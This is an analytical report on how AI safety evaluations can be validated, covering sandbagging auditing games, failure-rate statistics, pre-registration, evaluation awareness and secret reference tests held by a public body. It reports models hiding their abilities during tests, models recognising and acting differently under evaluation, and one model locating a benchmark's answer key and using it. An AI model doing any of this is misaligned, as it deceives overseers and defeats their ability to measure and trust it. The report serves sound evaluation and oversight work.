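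A game run by UK AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic did include harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a red team that prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid abilities during tests. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones. It could study transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it could not train them. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. According to a post about the paper, the blue team put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each harmless model and at 25% for the sandbagger it missed, which it called the only model fit to deploy.

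The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. However, training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was a poor way to identify sandbaggers. But a validator who wants to know what a model can do may not need to identify them, and can train the model on a few correct examples before measuring its performance.

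This was a hard case because the red team trained the models specifically to defeat the blue team. One team's work on a handful of models can't give reliable error rates, and models that learned to sandbag on their own might resist this kind of training better. A validator should therefore treat finding planted flaws as a minimum requirement for its methods, not as proof that they will find natural ones.

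### How much a clean result supports

Suppose a model produces no failures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the validator can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. The bound applies only to the population that the 300 test items came from, so if they were all single messages in English, it does not cover long conversations or other languages.

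Kaur's calculations show how quickly the required number of trials grows as the harm becomes rarer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the last column applies to a perfect score on it. That score would be good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. But a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would almost always get a perfect score too, and it could still fail many times with millions of users.

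Test items are often variations on a few templates, which makes them less informative than independent ones. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. With ten items per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 items provide as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

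The failure rate also depends on whether testers count prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five answers per prompt, but the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer, which is the rate users would experience.

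Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more data than setting an upper bound on the rate for one. Kaur calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The suites' power ranged from 15% to 59%, with AdvBench at 23% and HarmBench at 19%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Seven of the eight suites were large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate for a single model, but none was large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

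This measure of current practice is fairly crude. Kaur assumed the failure rates and took only the size of each suite from the suites themselves. The suites with the highest and lowest power don't measure harmful answers. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the other is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur also looked at nine documents in which developers reported safety results and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. The newest of those documents dates from May 2025, so reporting may have improved since. These limitations don't affect the arithmetic in the table.

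In the water example, the validator could report that the model gave harmful answers to 6% of 500 newly written requests, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 8.5%. It would also state who wrote and scored the requests, which users and product they represent, and which kinds of attack they leave out. This result would contradict the developer's claim of a rate below 4%. A handful of examples would have been enough to support a weaker claim, such as that the model sometimes refuses.

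### What banks do

US bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years. Banks use quantitative models to estimate things like credit losses, and an error in a model can distort every decision based on it. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, models should generally be validated by people who are not responsible for developing or using them and who do not "have a stake in whether a model is determined to be valid". Developers may do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party reviews it critically.

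The regulators called the aim "effective challenge" and said it requires incentives, competence and influence. Influence is easy to overlook in discussions of AI evaluation, but an expert validator with no conflicts of interest could still achieve nothing if nobody has to act on its findings. SR 11-7 told banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until they had fixed the problems.

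In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It still calls for effective challenge by people independent enough to stay objective. But it puts the rigour of the review above the organisational structure, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as new and rapidly evolving. Anyone who cites bank rules as a precedent for AI should therefore cite the 2011 version as history, not as current policy.

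Bank validators can also work for the bank whose models they check, which would not close the independence gap as defined here. Internal validation makes more sense in banking because, according to the 2011 guidance, the bank as a whole bears the risk of a bad model. If an AI developer's test misses a danger to water systems, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so the case for an external validator is stronger.

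Banks also compare a model's forecasts with what later happened. AI developers could do this for common failures by checking whether the failure rate in logged conversations matches the rate their test predicted, but they can't do it for catastrophes that have never happened.

### Validators who share the builder's assumptions

Independent validators can still make the same mistakes as the builder. Suppose 30 of the 500 answers in the water test are harmful, but the developer's scorer and the validator's scorer both recognise only the same 10. Both report 2% instead of the true 6%, and their kappa is a perfect 1. The 2011 bank guidance warned banks that a close match between a model and a benchmark can give "a false degree of comfort".

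It is hard for a validator to avoid relying on the evaluation's builder. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note that much of the necessary expertise is in the private sector, and that interpreting results accurately can require detailed knowledge of how the builder developed the test. But the more a validator learns from the builder, the more likely it is to adopt the builder's view of what could go wrong.

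A validator can reduce this problem by listing the ways harm could happen and writing its own items before it reads the developer's. It can also add to the rescoring sample answers that water engineers already know are harmful, and count how many each scorer catches. In the example, this could reveal the 20 missed failures even though the two scorers agree.

The same caution applies when outside results support a developer's own. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that findings from METR's tests were consistent with its own assessment of how its new models affect the pace of AI research. How much those findings strengthen the assessment depends on how much METR's methods and assumptions differed from Anthropic's.

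### Models that recognise a test

A test that covers the right population and is scored accurately can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest release did best. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

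Developers report signs that models can tell when they are being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated and didn't always say so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic study of models' internal activity that found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The paper also describes a March 2026 case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

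The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that another team found adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect may depend on the model and the behaviour, so a validator can't assume it is either large or negligible.

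Where the effect exists, it limits some claims more than others. If a model breaks into a simulated network during a test, it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim that a model rarely misbehaves is more vulnerable. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the safety limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 points higher in real use, the true rate would be 25%, which is above the limit. Running more of the same tests would not help, because every run would have the same problem.

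Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving a model the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and measuring the difference. Some tasks, such as a staged attack on a water system, may have no realistic equivalent in ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. It tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI lab, and whether they could distinguish the simulation from real deployment.

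Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its internal activity so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. In one experiment, this worked on a model that researchers had trained to act differently when it recognised a test. A validator without such access may have to withhold its conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

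## What would pre-registering evaluation protocols fix?

A validator who arrives after a test can rescore the answers and write new items, but usually can't see the runs that the developer discarded. Pre-registration addresses this by having the tester write down, before anyone sees a result, how the test will work and what each result will mean, and leave a dated copy where the tester can't alter it. In the earlier example, the developer who reported the best of ten runs would have to commit to one, and its unsafe model's chance of passing would fall from 91% to 21%.

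The tester can still change its plan. But anyone with both documents can compare the report with the plan and ask why they differ.

### What a protocol has to fix

In the water example, the developer wants to show that its safeguards work. The table gives a short protocol for testing them, with invented numbers, and lists the changes that each entry guards against.

| Item | What a tester could otherwise do after seeing results | Sample entry |
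|---|---|---|
| Claim | Narrow the claim to fit the result | Fewer than 4% of requests for help with attacking a water system, made by people with little training through the public chat service, get a harmful answer within five attempts |
| Population | Drop requests that the model handled badly | The 2,000 requests in the sealed file: 1,400 single messages and 600 long conversations |
| Sampling | Redraw until the sample looks good | 700 single messages and 300 long conversations, drawn at random with a seed taken from the next day's national lottery numbers |
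| Model version | Test a safer version than the one it releases | Release candidate 3, with the safeguards that will ship |
| Elicitation budget | Stop trying once the model looks safe | Five attempts per request, reworded by a named attacker model with fixed instructions |
| Scorer | Switch to a more lenient judge | A named judge model with fixed instructions. Two water engineers rescore all failures and 200 random passes, and their verdict is final. If they find a harmful answer among the passes, they score all 1,000 |
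| Exclusions | Discard failures as faulty | None. The team reruns any request that returns a server error |
| Threshold | Move the line | 29 failures or fewer is a pass |
| Stopping rule | Stop while the numbers look good | Nobody sees a total until the scorers have finished all 1,000 |
| Action | Explain away a bad result | Pass: release. 30 to 59 failures: strengthen the safeguards and test once more, on the 1,000 unused requests. 60 or more, or a second failure: no release, and notify the regulator |

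With 29 failures in 1,000, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 4%. A model with a true failure rate of 2% would pass this test about 98% of the time, one with a rate of 3% about half the time, and one with a rate of 4% about 4% of the time. The retest would raise the last model's chance of passing to about 8% if the new safeguards changed nothing, which is why the protocol allows only one retest. Nobody could work out these odds if the developer could change the rules later.

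The stopping rule can substantially change a model's chance of passing. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5%, and it passes if its measured rate is below 4%. On a test of 500 requests, it would pass about 13% of the time. If the team instead checks the cumulative failure rate after every 100 requests and stops the first time it is below 4%, the model's chance of passing rises to about 40%.

### Sealing the protocol and logging changes

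A developer may not want to publish a file of 2,000 prompts asking for help with attacking a water system, but it can publish a hash of the file instead. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a secure function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or construct a second file that matches it.

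The developer puts the protocol, the requests and the scoring instructions in one file, and adds a long random number so that outsiders can't confirm a guess at the contents. It then publishes the file's hash somewhere that records the date independently. After the test, it gives the file to the validator, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the validator knows that this exact file existed on that date.

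A matching hash doesn't show that testing began after the hash was published. The developer could also publish hashes of ten different protocols and reveal only the one that suits it, or never reveal any. Depositing the full file with a regulator solves most of these problems, since the regulator can count the protocols and read them without asking the developer, but the regulator then has to keep a dangerous file secure.

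Researchers already have a milder version of this arrangement. The Open Science Framework, a public repository, time-stamps research plans and can keep them hidden until the researchers release them. Such commitments are at an early stage for AI evaluations. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, the Manifund funding page for a project to supply them, reports a first conversation about a pilot. It also notes that a January draft from NIST, the US standards agency, compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration.

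When the plan changes, the tester should log what it had planned, what it did, why, and whether anyone had seen results by then. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides a good model in its table of nine numbered deviations, which lists each registered plan next to what happened. One entry describes a configuration error that halved the permitted length of some answers. Another describes the addition of a sixth AI model to the planned five, and a third describes a change of statistical method. Four entries are marked as resolved because the final study did what the plan required.

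### The record in medicine and psychology

Medicine has used registration for much longer. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, opened in 2000. Researchers who register there have to declare their primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers could have reported success in almost half of them if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

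Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused this striking drop. All of the later trials registered before publication and none of the earlier ones did, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. A shift towards comparing new drugs with effective older ones seems unlikely to explain the drop, because researchers used placebos about as often after 2000 (64% of trials) as before (60%).

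According to the paper's table, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened, so many of them probably registered partway through. Registration could still have limited what those researchers reported, but it came too late to limit how they designed the trials.

However, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug, even after accounting for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship.

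Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes, but 58 of the trials (87%) did not meet it. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

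The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check.

COMPare showed that misreporting was common at journals that had promised to prevent it. The team could find the discrepancies only because dated plans existed. But COMPare had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration improved reporting. It also didn't investigate why researchers switched outcomes or whether the switches made the treatment look better.

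Psychology has gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel and her colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports suffer less from selective publication and false positives. But researchers chose which format they used, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt.

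Studies that included ordinary pre-registration, without a journal's advance commitment, found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* cites two. In one, 64% of pre-registered papers had positive results, compared with 79% of others; in the other, the figures were 48% and 66%. The samples differ too much for a firm comparison. Still, the pattern fits the idea that part of the reduction in positive results comes from review of the plan and a promise to publish, neither of which a developer gets by only filing a protocol.

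### Pre-registered studies of AI

Gringras calls pre-registration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. Gringras's own *Safety Under Scaffolding*, first released in March 2026 and revised in October, is one of the exceptions. To find out whether safety scores still hold when a model works inside a scaffold, Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the draft answer. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits a task into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

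Under the plan, a scaffold would count as equivalent to direct use only if the 90% confidence interval for its effect lay entirely within a margin of ±2 percentage points. ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, and both intervals fell inside the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The two small effects were statistically significant, so without the margin Gringras could have defended either reporting them as harm or dismissing them as trivial.

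Gringras also had to report predictions that failed. Only one of four predictions about particular benchmarks held up, which was that the critic would make models less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with whatever the user thinks). Because the protocol fixed which models to test, Gringras had a clear reason to exclude 2,000 answers that were supposedly from Gemini 3 Pro but had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

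A judge model scored about 19% of the answers. To blind the judge, Gringras first removed traces of the scaffold and the tested model's identity from the text. The other answers were multiple-choice, and a fixed program extracted them. Replacing the judge with a simple search for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The drop under map-reduce may reflect the test format more than a change in safety. This scaffold removed the answer options from most of the sub-questions, and in a follow-up experiment, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed most scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras froze the design of that experiment before collecting data but labelled it exploratory because the idea came from the main results. Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. On the sycophancy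 questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Opus 4.6 had helped build the test software, so Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with another model.

#### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Pre-registration normally relies on the data not existing yet. A released AI model can answer at any time, so a researcher can run the whole study in secret and register it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the study along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then running it on the first qualifying model to come out. (P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result.)

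The researchers tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when presumably none were. In the other, models judged which day in each of 100 pairs of food diaries had fewer calories, which was the second day in about half the pairs. The researchers tested 20 models from four companies with 11 configurations of prompts and settings. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time.

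On the reviews, 17 of 23 successful hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) on the diaries. The team then registered the experiment, as it recommends, on March 25, 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok. When a simulated cheat chose its configuration strategically, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks.

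The diary result is weaker than it looks. A model guessing at random has about a 31% chance of picking the second day at least 53 times in 100. So about 69% of lucky hacks would fail on the next model by chance alone, close to the 73% observed. The reviews give better evidence that hacks are specific to a model. Given reviews in batches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13 of 100 as AI-written, while the next model labelled none. Whether a result was lucky or engineered hardly matters to a researcher, because the protocol blocks both.

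The average wait for a new model was about two weeks. A developer can't postpone a release decision until its next model is ready, but it can finalise a test on its current model and register the test before then. But unlike the researchers in this study, the developer controls how the next model is trained.

#### Templates

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a general procedure for AI evaluations with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. The evaluator registers the plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase, and files a final report explaining every deviation from it at the end of the sixth. They illustrate the procedure with five cases based on existing studies and one hypothetical case, which don't show how well it would work under the pressure of a launch. They also report that UK AISI said in 2024 that it uses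 pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

PREP-Eval deliberately leaves out detailed guidance on how to build a new test when existing ones are inadequate and on how to turn results into a deployment decision. A developer could therefore follow it closely and still have a poor test and no commitment to act on the results.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for a narrower purpose, experiments on how AI agents behave. To show why it is needed, Vaccaro tested whether models are subject to anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed a stronger effect than people typically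 do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

In the template, researchers list exact model versions, full prompts, retry limits and rules for handling refusals. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Readers should know about fifteen discarded prompts, even though they aren't evidence of misconduct, because the researcher may have kept the sixteenth for giving the expected answer.

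### Objections

#### Nobody can script open-ended red-teaming

Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol is poorly suited to purely exploratory work. A red team, for example, finds new attacks by following up on whatever the model does, which a script would prevent.

The usual reply is to separate exploration from confirmation. The red team explores freely and labels what it finds as exploratory. If it finds that the model gives dangerous answers when a request is disguised as a maintenance manual, the testers register a second test to measure how often the disguise works on new requests. Some findings, such as verified instructions for disabling a pump, don't need a second test.

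If the red team finds nothing, readers need to know how hard it tried. The protocol can specify the team's expertise, hours, access and definition of success in advance without scripting the prompts. Vaccaro's template also allows staged designs, in which the tester registers rules such as "if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%, use harder items".

Some evidence suggests that advance commitments don't make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

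#### A developer could train on a published protocol

Publishing the test items would spoil them, so the developer can publish the general method and a hash of the items instead. This hides the items from the public and rival companies, but not from the developer, which wrote them. Its training team could use the requests as training data, or learn that the test covers water systems and concentrate on that topic. Using a lottery seed to select from the 2,000 requests hides only which ones the test will use.

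A better solution is for the validator or a public body to write the items and hold them until the model is final. The developer would register everything else, but would have to give up control over the population of items, which pre-registration alone doesn't require.

#### Elicitation methods go out of date

The 20 models that Thomas and colleagues used came out in less than ten months. A protocol that fixes a scaffold in January may badly underestimate what a model can do by June. The developer could then defend a weak test by pointing out that it followed the protocol.

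The protocol can instead fix a compute budget and a rule for choosing the method. For example, it could require the team to try the three best scaffolds available on the test date, choose between them using separate practice tasks, and use a stated amount of compute on the real ones. It could also have an expiry date. For dangerous capabilities, testers should be free to add stronger methods at any time, provided they also report the registered result and base the decision on the higher score. This is less statistically clean, but it errs on the side of caution.

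#### Without checks, testers will deviate silently

The COMPare results make this the most serious objection. Compliance with registration was also patchy in medicine. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimated that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015, even though many major journals had required registration for years. Medical plans are at least often public, but if an AI protocol is confidential, outside volunteers can't check the reported results against it as the COMPare team did for trials.

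Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. The record would be more useful if someone had the job of checking it. A validator would need the sealed protocol, the log of deviations and automatic logs of every run on the model, including runs left out of the report. It would also need a way to enforce its findings, such as treating any undeclared change as a failed test. The medical journals faced no such consequence when they rejected the correction letters.

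Cheap experiments also make secret trial runs easier. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that pre-registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, since a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. That is a good argument for limiting researchers' choice of which version to report, but pre-registration alone can't do this if they tried the versions before registering.

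### A bad population stays bad

Suppose the team in the first version of the water test had dropped the single-flaw tasks in March, registered the remaining 1,000 tasks in April and run the test in May. The report would match the protocol exactly and the hash would verify, but the score would still be 14% instead of 37%. The team could have learned which tasks to drop by trying them on an earlier model first.

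In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras mistakenly registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised that they asked models for facts about AI, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism (a standard component of language models). Gringras registered a replacement set in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control. Readers can see the change because the first plan was on record. But registration hadn't caught the mistake, and if nobody had noticed it, the study would have reported answers to factual questions as a measure of sycophancy.

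Registration can likewise leave a lenient threshold or an irrelevant claim in place. The remedy is to have a validator review the protocol before the test, as journals do with registered reports. Neither side knows the score at that stage, so if a developer objects that the single-flaw tasks are unrealistic, both sides have to argue the point without knowing whether the tasks would help or hurt the model.

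## Could a public body hold the reference tests?

Even when a validator reviews the protocol in advance, the developer writes the tasks. A public body could write them instead, keep them secret and test every developer's models on them under the same terms. Such a set of tasks is a reference population. In the water example, an agency would hold the 2,000 practice intrusions. A developer could still argue that the single-flaw tasks were unrealistic, but it couldn't drop them.

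### From writing the tasks to publishing the scores

The agency would first publish a blueprint that fixes the mix of single-flaw tasks, tasks that chain several flaws, and full break-ins. It could then hire four teams to write 500 tasks each without seeing one another's work. A leak from one team would expose only a quarter of the tasks. If models did far better on one team's tasks than on the others', reviewers would know to check that team's tasks for mistakes. People who hadn't written the tasks would try a sample of them to confirm that each one can be solved.

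The agency would encrypt the tasks, record who opens them and publish a hash of the file. The hash protects developers as well as the public, because it stops the agency from secretly changing the test for a company it dislikes.

To test a model, the agency could run it on government computers, take the tasks to a locked-down machine at the developer's site, or send them over the internet to the developer's servers. Sending them is easiest, but the developer could then keep a copy of every task.

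Afterwards the agency would publish the scoring rules, a few sample tasks and every model's score with its margin of error. It would also release retired tasks so that outsiders could check them for errors, but withhold any that would help an attacker. Mistakes are harder to catch when tasks are secret, and the errors in FrontierMath's mostly unpublished problems went uncorrected for a year and a half.

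### Face recognition tests

NIST, the US standards agency, already tests face recognition software in much this way. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) lists six kinds of image: visa photos, mugshots, webcam images, selfies, "in the wild" photos and images of child exploitation. Developers can't legally possess the last kind in most countries, so they couldn't have built that part of the test themselves. A public body might hold test material on biological weapons for a similar reason.

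*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the main rules. NIST first runs the software on a separate set of validation images to confirm that its output matches the output on the developer's machines. The software may not learn from the test photos or contact any server. If NIST catches the software trying to connect, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. A developer may submit new software only once every four months, partly to limit how quickly it can tune the software to the test.

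Developers also give up control over publication. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST publishes all results under the developer's name, and a developer can't withdraw without leaving a record once NIST has received its software. Developers therefore can't test many versions and show only the best, as companies did on Chatbot Arena. In return, NIST promises to use the software only for the agreed test and not to share it without permission.

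Participation is voluntary, but Biometric Update reports that many customers expect or require a NIST result before signing a contract. AI developers face less of this pressure. That may change, since NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation when the federal government buys AI systems.

NIST's face recognition tests are a limited precedent. Developers can submit software that differs from the version they sell, so a test of frontier models would need an extra check that the tested and released models match. Face recognition is also easier to score, because NIST can know in advance whether two photos show the same person. A simulated break-in may take hours to run and need a judge to score partial progress.

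### Volkswagen's emissions tests

US regulators tested car emissions by running cars on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise such a test, partly because the steering wheel didn't turn, and switch on the full emission controls only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable instruments while driving cars on ordinary roads.

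A secret sequence of speeds would have made cheating harder, but the software could still have detected the rollers. An AI model may likewise detect that it is being tested even when the tasks are new to it, and it may learn to do so without anyone intending it. The agency would therefore need an equivalent of the road test. For example, it could open ordinary accounts after a model's release, send new requests through them and compare the results with those from the official test.

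### How fast a sealed test leaks

Suppose the agency draws a random 20% of its task bank for each test, and the developer's servers log every task used. After one test, 80% of the bank is unexposed. The second test draws from the whole bank, including tasks already exposed, so it leaves 80% of 80%, or 64%, unexposed. After n tests, the unexposed share is 0.8ⁿ.

The table applies this to a bank of requests for help attacking a water system. The model gives harmful answers to 6% of fresh requests, but in this worst case its developer has trained it to refuse every leaked request.

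| Tests so far | Bank still unexposed | Failure rate the next test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 80% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 64% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.6% |

If the limit is 4%, the model will probably fail its first test. By the third test, its expected score is below the limit, even though it is no safer on fresh requests.

At NIST's pace of one submission every four months, the first five tests would take 16 months. Testing a company that releases four models in two months would expose 59% of the task bank in that time, or 83% if the agency tested two candidates for each release. With a bank of 2,000 tasks, four tests would expose about 1,180, and the agency would have to write that many new tasks every two months to keep up with that one company.

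The agency could avoid drawing the same task twice, but then five tests would use up the bank. It could draw 5% each time instead of 20%, which would leave 81% of the bank unexposed after four tests but double the margin of error. Keeping a separate record of exposed tasks for each developer would also help, because a task that one company has logged may still be new to the others.

Preventing leaks is cheaper than replacing tasks. If precautions cut the leak risk for each used task to 10%, each test will expose 2% of the bank on average, and about 82% will remain unexposed after ten tests.

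A no-logging rule forbids the developer from keeping copies of the tasks, but an outsider can hardly verify compliance on the developer's own servers. A ban on training with test data is also hard to verify, although the agency can look for breaches by comparing a model's scores on used and unused tasks, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. On-site testing on machines the agency controls gives the best protection because the developer never receives the tasks. The developer could still learn from the scores by repeatedly submitting new versions, so the agency would also need a limit on submissions like NIST's.

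### Keeping scores comparable

When the agency replaces leaked tasks, the new ones may be harder or easier. Exam boards deal with this by using some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both the old and new versions of an exam.

Suppose model A solves 40% of the anchor tasks in January. In July, model B solves 50% of the same anchors and 40% of the new tasks. B's odds of success are 1:1 on the anchors and 2:3 on the new tasks, so the new tasks reduce the odds by a third. The same reduction would lower A's odds from 2:3 to 4:9, which means A would have solved about 31% of the new tasks, so B's 40% is an improvement.

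CAISI uses a similar method, called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting this formula to results from many models and tasks puts them all on one scale. For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including some benchmarks from its earlier reports. A 400-point difference on its scale means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. In May, CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, about a 14-fold difference in odds.

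Anchors are the tasks most likely to leak, because the agency keeps reusing them. B would get the same scores if it were no better than A, the new tasks were no harder than the anchors, and B's developer had trained it on the anchors. The agency can distinguish these explanations by running A on the new tasks. A score near 31% would mean the new tasks are harder, while a score near 40% would suggest that the anchors have leaked. The agency therefore needs lasting access to old models, including those developers have withdrawn from sale.

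### What governments test now

The May 2026 agreements brought the number of American developers working with CAISI to five. That count includes Anthropic and OpenAI, whose 2024 agreements CAISI had also updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

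CAISI combines its own tests with tests developed by others. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, it wrote private tests on rewriting programs, hijacking AI agents and refusing dangerous requests. It also used several public tests from university researchers and two that OpenAI had developed, even though it was comparing OpenAI's model with competitors on them. OpenAI's model didn't come first on either of those two, so there is no sign that OpenAI's role in developing them helped its model.

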